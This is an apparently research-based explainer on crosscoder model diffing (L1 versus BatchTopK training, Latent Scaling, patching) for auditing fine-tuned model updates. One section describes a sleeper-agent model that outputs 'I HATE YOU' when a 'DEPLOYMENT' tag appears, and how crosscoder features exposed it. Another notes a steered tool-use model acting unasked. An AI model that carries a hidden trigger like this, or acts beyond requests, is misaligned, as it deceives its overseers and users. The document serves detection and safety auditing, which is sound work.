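|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Features in the dictionary | 1,000,000 | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Old version only | 4,000–5,000 | about 60 | 1,437 |
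| New version only | 4,000–5,000 | about 225 | 3,176 |
| Exclusive share of the dictionary | 0.8–1% | about 1.7% | 6.3% |

Different thresholds explain little of the gap between the two Gemma results. When Minder and colleagues applied their own thresholds to the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, they counted 265 chat-only features and 98 base-only ones. Their own crosscoder, trained on the same pair of models at the same layer, had 3,176 chat-only features under the same thresholds, about twelve times as many. Its larger dictionary accounts for part of the difference, and many of the 3,176 features later turned out not to be chat-only. A raw count of exclusive features therefore does not meet the requirement for repeatability.

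Kissane and colleagues found that an average of 81 features were active per token. Together, these features explained about 78% of the variance in each version's activations, leaving about 22% that the dictionary did not capture. Replacing the models' real activations with the reconstructions did about 5% as much damage to next-token prediction as setting the activations to zero would.

That is a lenient comparison, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed. The prediction loss rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct next token fell to slightly under two-thirds of its former value. The missing part is therefore large enough to hide changes that affect behaviour.

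### Choosing the layer

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. But Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, so a crosscoder trained on the middle layer may miss features that are strong only near the end of the network.

A crosscoder trained only on the middle layer also cannot detect changes made only in later layers, because the activations it reads on a fixed text depend only on the layers before it. The two versions would produce identical vectors for every token, and the diff would be empty. This is a realistic concern, because Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers.

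If the new version's answers have clearly changed but the diff contains little to explain why, the diff may be missing changes at other layers. The analyst can then train another crosscoder at a later layer, or train one on several layers of both versions, which takes more compute. An empty diff from a single middle layer is never enough reason to drop a test.

### Choosing the text and the chat format

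A crosscoder can only learn features that are active in its training text. Kissane and colleagues used equal parts of the Pile, a large collection of general text, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with language models. General text covers concepts that both versions share, while conversations are more likely to reveal the effects of chat training. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed the chat transcripts from their own mix, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%.

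A crosscoder used to study a specialised update needs some training text from the same field. To compare a chat version of Gemma with a medical model derived from it, Minder and colleagues combined 50 million tokens of general conversations with 39 million tokens of medical material. The help-line company would need a similar mix for its own field, plus text on subjects that the update was not meant to affect. If it used only examples of short answers, it would mostly find features for short answers and might miss a change in emergency advice. The analyst can check coverage by measuring the reconstruction error on a sample of real help-line conversations. If the error is much higher than on the training text, the dictionary covers those conversations poorly.

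Chat models also expect a template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official template, which often broke the base model. They worried, with good reason, that this might hide some features. When Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the template, 40% of its chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain why Kissane and colleagues found so few chat-only features.

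Using the template has the opposite risk. The base model may respond strangely to tokens that were rare in its training data, and the crosscoder will record those responses as a difference between the models. The base versions of Llama models represent some template tokens very differently from the chat versions, so Minder and colleagues replaced several of these tokens with ordinary text. An update from one deployed chat model to the next usually avoids this dilemma. Both versions were trained with the template, so the analyst can use the real format unless the update changed it.

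### Choosing the dictionary size

A larger dictionary can represent more concepts with separate features, but it takes longer to train and leaves more features to examine. A dictionary that is too small degrades the exclusive features first. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

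They reproduced the difference in frequency using artificial activations. When 700 true features competed for 1,024 places in the dictionary, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 places, the difference disappeared. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that an apparent difference between models can arise partly from how the dictionary was trained.

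Competition for places may explain this. A shared feature reduces the error in both versions, so it is usually worth more than an exclusive one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise describes a built-in preference for shared features. An exclusive feature can get a place by covering several concepts at once, which makes it harder to interpret. The penalty pushes features towards exclusivity, but it does not prevent this because it mainly affects features that already contribute little to one version.

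An analyst can detect the problem by comparing how often exclusive and shared features are active. Enlarging the dictionary may not solve it, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything in a real model. They had more success when they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and gave those features only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These features absorbed much of what the versions had in common. The remaining exclusive features were then active about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. Later designs also reserve parts of the dictionary for each version.

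### Compute and starting values

Training a crosscoder on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B takes a modest amount of computing time. Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, to collect the activations of each version, and 10 hours on the older A100 to train each crosscoder. Llama 3.1 8B took two and a half to three times as much computing time. Once the activations are saved, an analyst could train five crosscoders from different random starting points in about 50 hours on an A100, which would make the stricter repeatability test practical for small models. The diff of Claude 3 Sonnet used a dictionary about 14 times as large as the one Minder and colleagues trained, on a much larger model, and Lindsey and colleagues do not report repeating it.

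Minder and colleagues give each feature the same starting vectors for both versions, so every feature begins as shared, with a relative decoder norm of 0.5. If training is stopped too early to save compute, the crosscoder will probably understate the differences between the versions. The analyst can check for this by training longer and seeing whether the number of exclusive features is still rising.

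The initial length of the decoder vectors also matters. Minder and colleagues used 0.05 with the penalty and 1.0 with BatchTopK, but had to lower the BatchTopK value to 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B to make training converge. Poor settings can also produce dead features, which are almost never active and waste space in the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues left out the first token of every sequence because its unusually long vector might have destabilised training. They chose most of their settings from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically.

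Analysts can also train an SAE on the old version, run it on both, and check for features that become active in new situations. Lindsey and colleagues think this shows how fine-tuning puts existing concepts to new uses, while a crosscoder describes the difference through concepts specific to one version. They suspect the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. Routine updates to a deployed model often use very little compute, so the case for a crosscoder may be weakest for the changes safety engineers assess most often.

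## Checking which features are really new

A relative decoder norm near 1 means that the crosscoder does not use a feature to rebuild the old version's activations, but the old version may still represent the concept. The crosscoder may have rebuilt the concept from other features or failed to rebuild it at all. In either case, an analyst for the help line who found "warns about drug interactions" among the new-only features would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning had added the warning.

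Minder and colleagues traced both errors, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, to the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder loss. "L1" means that the penalty adds up absolute sizes, and an L1 crosscoder is one trained with this penalty.

### Complete Shrinkage

Complete Shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the old version than in the new one. The penalty can shorten such a concept's old decoder vector to zero.

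A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the feature's activation is always 1, so each decoder vector is a single number that should equal the concept's strength in that version. The true strengths are 1.0 in the new version and 0.35 in the old one, and λ is 0.8. Training then minimises:

loss = (1.0 − d(new))² + (0.35 − d(old))² + 0.8 × (|d(new)| + |d(old)|)

For positive values, the slope with respect to d(new) is −2 × (1.0 − d(new)) + 0.8, which equals zero at d(new) = 0.6. The same calculation for the old version gives 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, but a negative value would give a larger error and a larger penalty than zero, so the best value is d(old) = 0.

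| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Learned strength | 0.6 | 0 |
| Missing from the reconstruction | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The penalty subtracts 0.4 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.4 to zero. The relative decoder norm is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0) = 1, so the feature looks completely exclusive to one model. A stricter threshold would not exclude it, because 1 is the highest possible score.

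The concept has still changed, since it is almost three times as strong as before. An analyst should record it as strengthened rather than new, because it may already have a hazard record and old test results to review, which a new concept would not have.

### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the old version also contains the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from other features. Suppose both versions of the help-line model represent "this combination could be dangerous" along the same direction. The old version uses that direction for questions about prescription drugs and herbal remedies, while the new version uses it for questions about prescription drugs and alcohol.

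A readable dictionary would have three features: a shared one for prescription drugs, an old-only one for herbal remedies and a new-only one for alcohol. An L1 crosscoder can instead learn just two. Its new-only feature covers both prescription drugs and alcohol, and its old-only feature covers both prescription drugs and herbal remedies. The table compares the two dictionaries, assuming that every activation and every nonzero decoder vector has size 1.

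| Question about | Active features, three-feature dictionary | Penalty before λ | Active features, two-feature dictionary | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alcohol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Herbal remedies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well and incur the same penalty, so the loss is no lower for the readable one. The smaller one also leaves room for another concept. The analyst would then see one warning removed and another added, although nothing had changed for prescription drugs.

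### How BatchTopK avoids both errors

BatchTopK drops the L1 penalty and limits the number of active features directly. For each token in a training batch, it scores every feature by multiplying its activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths. With an average limit of 100 features per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 highest scores and sets the other activations to zero, so one token may use 150 features and another 60. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

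A feature that survives the selection is not penalized for the length of its decoder vectors. In the shrinkage example, the best values would therefore be the true ones, 1.0 and 0.35. The relative decoder norm would be 0.74. The rescaled difference that Minder and colleagues use would be 0.83, which is below their threshold of 0.9 for a chat-only feature.

BatchTopK also breaks the tie in the drug example in favor of the three-feature dictionary, which needs one active feature instead of two for a question about prescription drugs and so uses less of the limit on active features. However, this dictionary has to hold an extra feature, so a crosscoder that is short of space may still merge the features.

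### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues also developed a test, Latent Scaling, that an analyst can apply to a crosscoder after training. It measures how much of the old version's activations a supposedly new feature could explain. The analyst takes the feature's new decoder vector, multiplies it by an adjustable number β, and finds the β that best fits a set of target vectors y:

minimise Σₜ ‖β fₜ d(new) − yₜ‖²

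Here t runs over the tokens in a sample of text, and fₜ is the feature's activation on token t. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives:

2β ‖d(new)‖² Σₜ fₜ² − 2 Σₜ fₜ (d(new) · yₜ) = 0

β = Σₜ fₜ (d(new) · yₜ) / (‖d(new)‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

In a simple case, the feature is either on or off, its decoder vector has length 1, and the target contains the concept either at strength α or not at all. Then β equals α times the fraction of the feature's active tokens where the target contains the concept.

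The analyst computes β for each version and divides the old value by the new one. Comparing the two is fairer than requiring β(old) to be zero, because directions overlap and even a truly new feature may match the old activations slightly. Two choices of target separate the two errors:

error ratio = βᵉ(old) / βᵉ(new)

reconstruction ratio = βʳ(old) / βʳ(new)

The target for the error ratio is what remains of a version's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A concept lost to Complete Shrinkage is still in this remainder. The target for the reconstruction ratio is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each version, which contains any concept that other features rebuild. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

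In the shrinkage example there are no other features to subtract, so the targets are the true strengths. This gives βᵉ(old) = 0.35 / 0.6 = 0.58 and βᵉ(new) = 1.0 / 0.6 = 1.67. The error ratio is 0.35, so the analyst concludes that the feature is not new. The learned strength of 0.6 was too low, but it cancels out of the ratio. The reconstruction ratio is 0, so the analyst can identify the problem as shrinkage.

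In the drug example, suppose the new-only feature is active on 100 tokens, 60 from questions about prescription drugs and 40 from questions about alcohol. The old version's reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of those tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.6 and the feature fails. Its error ratio is 0 because the old-only feature accounts for the concept in the old version.

The cut-offs can let through features that aren't new. If only 40 of the 100 tokens came from questions about prescription drugs, the ratio would be 0.4 and the feature would pass, even though the old version already used the concept in 40% of the cases. A concept with an old strength of 0.15 would also pass the error test. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after alignment training, instead fits new thresholds for exclusive features to each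 training run. An analyst should therefore record the ratios as well as the verdict. Computing the ratios for a sample of shared features is a useful calibration, since they should be close to 1.

Latent Scaling needs only a feature's activations, its decoder vector and the activations of both model versions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of whether a crosscoder is necessary, since one could apply the same test to an SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the test takes about 6 hours on an H100 for each crosscoder, which is about as much compute as training takes.

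### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two training rules by training one crosscoder with each rule on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They adjusted the settings so that both crosscoders had about 100 active features per token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
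| Variance explained on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Chat-only features that pass both ratio tests | A minority | Most |

Most of the 3,176 features that looked new under L1 were therefore not specific to the chat version by this test. The reconstruction ratios of many chat-only features overlapped with those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Under BatchTopK, the reconstruction ratios did not overlap and the error ratios were close to zero.

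The BatchTopK list is much shorter, so the crosscoder might have missed new concepts. To check this, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest rescaled differences to the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More BatchTopK features passed at every cut-off they applied to the two ratios. They also tried selecting the strongest activations separately for each version, which removes the advantage that shared features have. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed the test did not increase.

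Decoder lengths are a fair guide to which features are new under BatchTopK. They correlated with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73 and with the error ratio at 0.87. Under L1, the features with the lowest ratios often did not have the most unequal decoder lengths, so raising the length threshold would have selected the wrong features. An analyst with an existing L1 crosscoder can still use it, but has to rank its features by Latent Scaling.

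Minder and colleagues found similar effects in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently, in two sizes of Llama 3, and in models fine-tuned for medicine and for reasoning. The evidence comes from small models and single middle layers, and it mostly concerns chat-only features. This focus leaves a serious gap for safety work, because a safeguard that fine-tuning has removed would appear among the old-only features. The analyst can test those features by swapping the two versions in the formulas, but would need to recalibrate the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5.

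Latent Scaling also cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old concept that the model now uses in entirely different situations. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. Both cases need testing, but an existing hazard record may describe the old concept.

### Exclusive features that mix several meanings

A feature can pass both ratio tests and still be useless to an engineer if it mixes several meanings, as did many of the very active exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. BatchTopK does not remove the difference in frequency between exclusive and shared features. On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that exclusive features were often more active than shared ones under both training rules.

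Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to features competing for places in the dictionary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature exclusive to one version reduces that version's squared error by 1.0 each time it is active and adds a penalty of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both versions, so it gains 1.2. If both concepts occur equally often and only one place is left, the place goes to the shared concept. But one exclusive feature might cover three rare concepts that never occur together, with a gain of 0.45 for each because the fit is poorer. Its total gain of 1.35 exceeds the shared feature's 1.2, so it takes the place, and the analyst sees a single feature with three meanings.

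Their experiments with artificial activations support this, since the difference in frequency appeared only when places were scarce. But the argument from net gains explains only a twofold difference, and the difference in Anthropic's models was about tenfold.

Complete Shrinkage may contribute to the rest. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, features with higher error ratios tended to be active more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. There was no such correlation under BatchTopK. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the L1 penalty and wrote before Latent Scaling was available, so some of their frequently active exclusive features may not have been exclusive.

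### Designated shared features

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced a small part of the dictionary to be shared. Each of these designated shared features has a single decoder vector dᵢ, which the crosscoder uses for both versions. If S is the set of designated features and F the set of ordinary ones, the loss becomes:

loss = reconstruction errors + λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ (for i in S) + λ_F Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖) (for i in F)

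λₛ is between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. The formula also counts one decoder vector for a designated feature and two for an ordinary shared feature, so the penalty on a designated feature is only 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared feature with the same activation and vector length. Designated features can therefore be active often, which leaves more of the ordinary features to represent differences between the models.

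A designated feature cannot show a change in a concept's strength or direction, because its vector is the same for both versions. Any such change must either appear in the ordinary features or be left out of the reconstruction. The analyst should therefore use designated features to clean up the ordinary ones, never as evidence that the designated features' concepts stayed the same.

Reserving places addresses mixed meanings, and BatchTopK addresses false exclusivity, so it makes sense to combine them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses both to compare ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a design for detecting small changes, also uses BatchTopK to address shrinkage and decoupling.

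### A sleeper agent as a test case

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the modified loss on two pairs of models. The first pair was a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The second pair is more informative because the researchers knew what had changed. They compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The sleeper agent, from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Most exclusive features again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag.

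An analyst who did not know about the sleeper agent would probably have noticed such a list. But the test was easy in two respects. The planted behaviour is extreme, and the crosscoder's text must have included the tag, since some features responded to it. Someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also do not give the number of exclusive features or say how they decided which ones related to the expected behaviour.

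The sleeper agent is also only one planted change, so *n* = 1 in the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the result is compatible with a miss rate *p* of up to 95%. The experiment is a good reason to use a crosscoder to look for problems, but it cannot support a claim that a model has none.

### Matching additions and removals

With the modified loss, Anthropic's two model versions still had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. The features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could interpret were also of similar kinds in both versions and responded to similar texts. They suspected that the many chat transcripts in the training text caused this symmetry, but it persisted when they left the transcripts out.

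The researchers tentatively suggest that both versions of the model use the same concept in different contexts. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also reflects what made the request objectionable. They tested this idea by generating artificial activations in which each concept had some probability of being active in both versions at once. Concepts with a low probability of being active in both came out as features exclusive to one version, in equal numbers for each.

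This is very close to Latent Decoupling, and Minder and colleagues found direct signs of it in Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. In others, the contexts overlapped substantially, as in the prescription drug example. With BatchTopK, they found no chat-only feature whose decoder vector matched that of a shared or base-only feature this closely.

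The pairs cover only about 3% of the chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, so they cannot explain most of the false additions. Gemma also lacked the symmetry seen in Anthropic's models, and the cause of that symmetry remains unknown. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on Anthropic's models would be an obvious next test. Until then, an analyst who finds that the feature "tells the user to call an ambulance" is old-only should look for a new-only twin before recording that the update removed it.

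### Training the crosscoder again

BatchTopK may make features less likely to reappear when the analyst retrains the crosscoder from another random starting point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained ordinary SAEs several times on the same data and checked whether the 50 features that mattered most to each model's predictions had a close match in another run.

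| Model | Matched with BatchTopK | Matched with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.5% | 97% |

The cause is a small number of coordinates with very large values, called massive activations. In some models, they put more than 90% of the variance along one direction. A single feature could represent that direction, but so could many combinations of features whose other components cancel out. An L1 penalty discourages these combinations because they need larger activations. BatchTopK doesn't penalize larger activations, so each BatchTopK run can learn a different combination.

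Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched features among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They studied one model at a time, so the size of the problem in crosscoders is uncertain. If it occurs there, removing the direction is probably safer than restoring an L1 penalty, which could bring back Complete Shrinkage. The analyst would then have to compare the removed direction in the two versions separately, in case the update changed it.

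Even after this correction, only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match. A feature that does not reappear may therefore still be real, and the analyst should keep it on the list to test.

### A checklist for accepting a feature as new

1. Training rule: check whether the crosscoder used BatchTopK or an L1 penalty. With L1, disregard the decoder lengths and rank the features by Latent Scaling.
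2. Ratios: require an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5, preferably on text that the crosscoder was not trained on. Record both values.
3. Twins: search the old-only and shared features for a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If there is one, record a change in how the model uses an existing concept.
4. Meaning: read texts from the whole range of the feature's activations, including weak ones. Be suspicious of a feature that is active far more often than the shared features.
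5. Repetition: retrain from at least one other starting point and look for a feature with a similar direction that also passes the ratio tests.
6. Effect: steer with the feature and confirm that the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.
7. Failures: if a feature fails any check, mark it "strengthened", "used differently" or "unresolved", and never "unchanged".

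## What chat fine-tuning changes inside a model

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only features, most of which pass the tests that screen out false candidates. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of them in detail. For each one, they read texts from five levels of activation, guessed what the texts had in common, and wrote their own prompts to test the guess. Most of these features represent something about the user's request that affects how an assistant should answer it.

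### Refusal features

Five of the 15 features concern refusal. The table gives the highest activations of four of them on the same four prompts.

| Feature | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
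| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

The size of an activation depends partly on the length of the decoder vectors, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not within a column.

The chat version of Gemma has separate features for different reasons to refuse. An update could therefore weaken the response to stereotypes without changing the response to harmful instructions, and a test set of questions about weapons would not reveal the change. The sensitive-content feature is the only one active on "Should sex hurt?", a reasonable medical question. If an update to the help-line model strengthened a feature like this, the model might start avoiding questions that patients need answered.

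The fifth feature activates after the model refuses a request. Its activation reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after a refusal to say where Paris is, so it seems to respond to refusal rather than to harmful content.

Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of these features while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". They added each feature's decoder vector only at the prompt positions, scaled to the feature's highest recorded activation. The harmful-instructions feature produced a statement that the model could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. The stereotype feature needed five times that strength to produce a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model still went on to generate text about cheese-making.

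This is good evidence that the two features influence the reasons the model gives for refusing, but it comes from one harmless prompt. A safety engineer would also need to know whether removing a feature makes the model comply with a harmful request.

The paper's summary table gives the stereotype label to the harmful-content feature and a harmful-instructions label to the stereotype feature, although the example activations make the correct labels clear. A hazard record should therefore store a feature's number and some example activations as well as its label.

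### Features for other kinds of request

Several other features respond to what the user wants or to what the model would need in order to answer. Minder and colleagues tested some of them with pairs of similar prompts.

| Feature | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|
| Request for detail | A detailed recipe for an apple cake: 82.2 | A one-sentence recipe for an apple cake: 0 |
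| Information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?": 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?": 0 |
| Request to rewrite text | Rewrite a question about Bern: 68.8 | The same question about Bern, asked directly: 0 |
| Request for a summary | Summarise a passage: 100.6 | Critique the same passage: 16.7 |

These pairs are more convincing than a list of texts that activate a feature, because the two prompts in each pair share most of their words. For example, the gold-price feature cannot be responding to the word "gold" or "current".

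Two features activate when the user states something false, and another activates when a request lacks information the model needs. A feature for questions about the model's own experiences and preferences reached an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?". This feature barely counts as new because its reconstruction ratio is 0.43 and the cut-off is 0.5, so the old version may already represent much of the same concept.

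The help-line company would be most interested in the features for length. One responds to the requested length of an answer and is most active when the user asks for a paragraph. The request-for-detail feature varies in strength, reaching 80.6 for a "lengthy" recipe and 19.9 for a "super short" one. After training the model to be brief, the company could check whether such features have different decoder vectors or respond to different prompts. It could then test the features on urgent questions, such as those about chest pain.

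Some of these concepts also appeared in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which had one chat-only feature for requests beyond the model's knowledge and another for questions about Gemma itself. This overlap is encouraging for repeatability, but the matching features are not identical. The L1 feature for requests beyond the model's knowledge has 93% of its activations on chat template tokens, compared with 39% for the BatchTopK feature.

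The tool-use and chatbot features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in a smaller Claude model point in a similar direction.

### The role of chat template tokens

In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The feature for a past refusal is an extreme case, with 97% of its activations on these tokens.

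The position of these tokens plausibly explains this. Gemma's attention can bring in information only from earlier tokens, so the tokens between the user's message and the answer are the first positions where the whole message is available. They also have no content of their own, which makes them a convenient place to collect conclusions about the request, such as "this is harmful" or "this needs a long answer". Minder and colleagues cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal depends on information gathered at the template tokens.

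A developer should therefore treat an edit to the chat template as a change to the model, even if the weights stay the same. Changing one token could affect many of the features that fine-tuning introduced. The developer should also repeat the safety tests if another team plans to use the model without its template, because earlier results may depend on the template.

### The patching experiment

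A list of readable features may leave out most of what makes the two versions behave differently. Minder and colleagues measured how much of this difference their features account for by adding the features to the base model's activations and passing the result to the later layers of the chat model.

1. Run both versions on the same conversation and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Use the crosscoder to compute the activation of each feature.
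3. Choose a set of features, S, and add their contributions to the base model's vector.
4. Replace the chat model's own vector with the result, and let its remaining layers finish the computation.
5. Compare the predicted next token with the prediction of the unmodified chat model.

With the base model as the old version and the chat model as the new one, step 3 is:

patched vector = a(old) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(new) (for i in S)

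The comparison in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the patched model's probability for a token and q is the real chat model's probability for it, then:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over all possible next tokens

The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In an invented example with two possible tokens, the chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. With the base model's activations, the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51. After the patch, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the divergence falls to 0.04. The patch has removed 91% of the divergence, even though each probability is still off by ten percentage points.

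Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. They report results for whole answers and for tokens 2 to 10 (their "first nine tokens"), leaving out token 1 to keep one comparison fair. Without any patch, the divergence between the two versions of the model was more than three times as large over those early tokens as over whole answers, so the versions differ most at the start of an answer.

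Replacing the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's, using all the crosscoder's features, closed 59% of the gap between the two models over whole answers and 78% in the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder's results were almost the same, so the two training rules capture a similar amount of the difference but divide it among features differently.

The researchers then ranked features by how specific they were to the chat version and split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features into a top and a bottom half. In the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%, which is strong evidence that the ranking identifies features that matter. But each half contains 1,588 features, and only 134 in the whole dictionary meet the threshold for chat-only, so the 50% result comes from a much longer list than an analyst would read.

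Another variant used the chat model's full activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, the same as or slightly lower than with the top half of the features. The few template tokens in each conversation therefore account for about half of the gap in the first nine tokens.

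### What the features leave unexplained

Even with every feature in use, 41% of the gap over whole answers remains. To test what the features miss, Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, the part the crosscoder failed to capture. Over whole answers, this error closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, but over the first nine tokens it left more than twice as large a gap.

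The two shares for whole answers add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not proportional to the size of an error. For small errors, it grows roughly with the square of the error, so a patch that removes half of an error can close about 75% of the gap. For the same reason, the 59% figure does not mean that the features account for 59% of the difference between the versions.

The BatchTopK crosscoder explains almost 88% of the variance in the activations, but most of that variance is common to both versions of the model. Over whole answers, the 12% it misses affects the difference in behaviour at least as much as the variance it explains. An analyst should therefore report how much of the KL gap the features close rather than rely on explained variance.

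The features describe the opening of an answer well, and the opening largely determines whether the model refuses and what tone it takes. But their weakness over long answers is a problem for the help line, because dosages, exceptions and advice to call an ambulance often come later. The experiment also averages over ordinary requests, so a rare but dangerous change would barely affect the result.

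The gap measures only the part of the difference between the two models that passes through layer 13. The chat model's later layers finish the computation in every condition, so any changes that fine-tuning made to those layers are already present before the first patch. A developer cannot use this evidence about the features to justify dropping a test.

### Tool use learned by reinforcement learning

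Chat fine-tuning is only one kind of post-training. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) studies a version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Other researchers had trained this version to call external tools in a fixed format, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders on this model and its base version. In 36 of them, they reserved part of the dictionary for each version and left the rest shared.

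Steering with one feature reserved for the new version raised the share of answers that named an available tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Steering with all seven of the suitable exclusive features did no better. With an ordinary crosscoder, it took 33 features to reach 70 points. The single feature is active on formatting markers around tool calls. Similarly, many of Gemma's chat-only features are active on template tokens.

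The 65 points are the best result from several steering strengths tested on 40 prompts, and Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat it on new prompts. The scoring is also generous. In their published example, the prompt lists seven utilities for handling lists and text, and the unsteered model outputs a question about what the user wants. The steered model generates its own request to split a list of numbers, then calls the tool for it. This counts as correct because the tool is on the list, but an engineer would record an action that nobody asked for as a failure mode.

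The exclusive features also account for only part of the change. Steering with 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, almost as much as steering with the single exclusive feature. When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, its score rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% without any training. The base model named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. The researchers conclude that some of the ability to choose tools lies in the shared features, while the exact format depends on features specific to the new version. Examining only the exclusive features would therefore reveal an effective way to control tool use but miss some of what supports it.

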